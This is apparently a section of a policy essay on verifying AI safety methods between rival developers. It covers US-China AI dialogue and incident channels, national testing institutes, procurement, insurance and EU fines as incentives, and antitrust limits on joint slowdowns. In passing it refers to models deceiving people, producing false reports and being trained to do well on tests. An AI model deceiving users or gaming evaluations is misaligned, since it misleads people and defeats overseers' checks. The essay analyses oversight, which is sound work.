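The U.S. and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. During the Chinese president's state visit that week, they agreed to continue it, with another exchange due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

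*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes nearly identical official statements, except that the White House wrote about "super intelligence", the American government's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council about "AI". This difference did not prevent an agreement, but a joint test of deception would need much closer agreement on definitions.

By November, the governments were also planning to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. This is the part most relevant to A and B, because countries that test in similar ways can at least understand each other's results. But the exchange wouldn't give a joint body access to anyone's model or authority to decide between two companies.

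China has institutions that could take part. Chinese universities and research organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The association is a network rather than one testing laboratory. China does not belong to the international network that includes the British and American institutes. Developers in each country would probably doubt that a foreign institute was independent of its government.

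At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, China's Zhipu AI signed the same general, voluntary safety commitments as the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The signatories said they would consider outside evaluations as appropriate, including those by independent evaluators and their home governments. That wording let each company continue to prefer its own country's assessor.

Access is also uneven, because many of China's leading models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed. If A were American and B Chinese, a Chinese institute would need A's consent to examine its model, and the American government might object on security grounds.

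A single body that both countries trusted would be hard to create under these conditions, so it would be more realistic for two national institutes to run the same agreed test separately. A Chinese developer that learned little when an American institute passed A would learn a great deal if a Chinese institute did, for the same reason that a customer would be impressed if B's own engineers passed A's method. The monitoring system in the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty worked similarly, with countries sharing data and making their own judgements.

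If the Chinese institute failed the method and the American one passed it, the dispute between the two developers would remain unresolved. The institutes should therefore agree in advance on how to handle disagreements, for example by exchanging transcripts and rerunning each other's tests.

### Making a verdict count without persuading anyone

B can adopt a method without believing the verdict on it if someone else rewards adoption or penalizes refusal. The adoption rule adds the reward or avoided penalty to the value B puts on the method itself. For example, suppose the method would save B $70 million if it worked, and B has heard only a pass from the leaning assessor, which leaves it 41% confident that the method works. The method is then worth about $29 million to B. Adopting it costs $60 million, so the reward or avoided penalty would have to be worth about $31 million.

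A large customer could give developer B a reason to retrain. If a government department bought only from developers that used the method or passed the same test, and the contract would bring B $40 million in profit, B would retrain even though it still thought the method probably didn't work. The department could set this requirement itself, without a new law and without persuading anyone at B.

Insurers could have a similar effect through premiums. Suppose an insurer expects false reports by B's model to cause a $1 billion claim once in 50 years, or $20 million a year on average. It thinks a working method would halve that and, based on its trust in the fair assessor, puts the chance that the method works at 79%. It could then cut B's premium by about $8 million a year. B would need four years of discounts to cover the missing $31 million, and by then it would have replaced the model several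 times.

Underwriters Laboratories, which American fire insurers supported from the 1890s to test electrical equipment, is a well-known precedent. But fires are hard to miss, whereas if a model deceives people successfully, nobody may ever make a claim, and insurers would lack the records they need to set a sensible price.

Legal penalties can be much larger. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, ten times what retraining would cost B. The Act doesn't require a method like A's, but a future rule could set a maximum rate of false reports in an approved test.

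A rule requiring certain results would be better than one requiring A's method. B could then comply using its own method, and A would have less to gain from influencing the regulator. The rule would still depend on the test, which companies would have a strong reason to train their models to do well on.

A more serious danger is that all three approaches make a verdict count whether or not it is correct. At the starting belief of 30%, about one in five passes from even the fair assessor would go to a useless method. If each developer decides for itself, some will probably spot the mistake or wait for more evidence, but a law would make them all adopt the useless method at once. Regulators should therefore demand more evidence than B would need for a voluntary decision, such as passes from two assessors using different tests, and should review the rule when new results appear.

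### Joint commitments and the antitrust suit

B's cost depends partly on its competitors. Suppose $45 million of the $60 million comes from customers who would switch to other developers while B retrained. If all the developers retrained together, B's cost would fall to about $15 million. With $70 million to save, B should then adopt at any belief above 21%, so its starting belief of 30% would be enough. In this example, a joint delay would do more to change B's decision than any verdict from the assessor.

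A joint delay might also be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

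Their case relies largely on what happened on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported his proposals. The companies might answer that supporting an idea in public does not commit them to carrying it out.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated such discussions, or at least issued "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The plaintiffs say they object to competitors making private arrangements, not to companies asking Congress, the White House or another agency for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust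 laws* (2026).

Antitrust law affects what rival developers A and B can safely promise each other. An agreement to share the cost of a test should be easier to defend than an agreement to delay their products if the method passes, because sharing the cost doesn't by itself reduce what customers can buy. American courts generally weigh the benefits of a technical standard against any harm to competition. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld liability against a maker of steel conduit that had packed a standards meeting with its supporters to keep a competing plastic product out of an electrical code. A could face similar accusations if it filled an arbiter's panel with its allies.

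If a joint delay is necessary, a government should order or explicitly permit it. Without that, each developer could sign a separate contract with the arbiter. B would promise to supply its matched copies, to let the assessor publish the result, and to reply publicly by a fixed date. It would make no promise to A about when to release its next model. A lawyer should still check the terms, because separate contracts can look like a common plan if every company signs the same one. B would still have to pay the full $60 million if it retrained alone.
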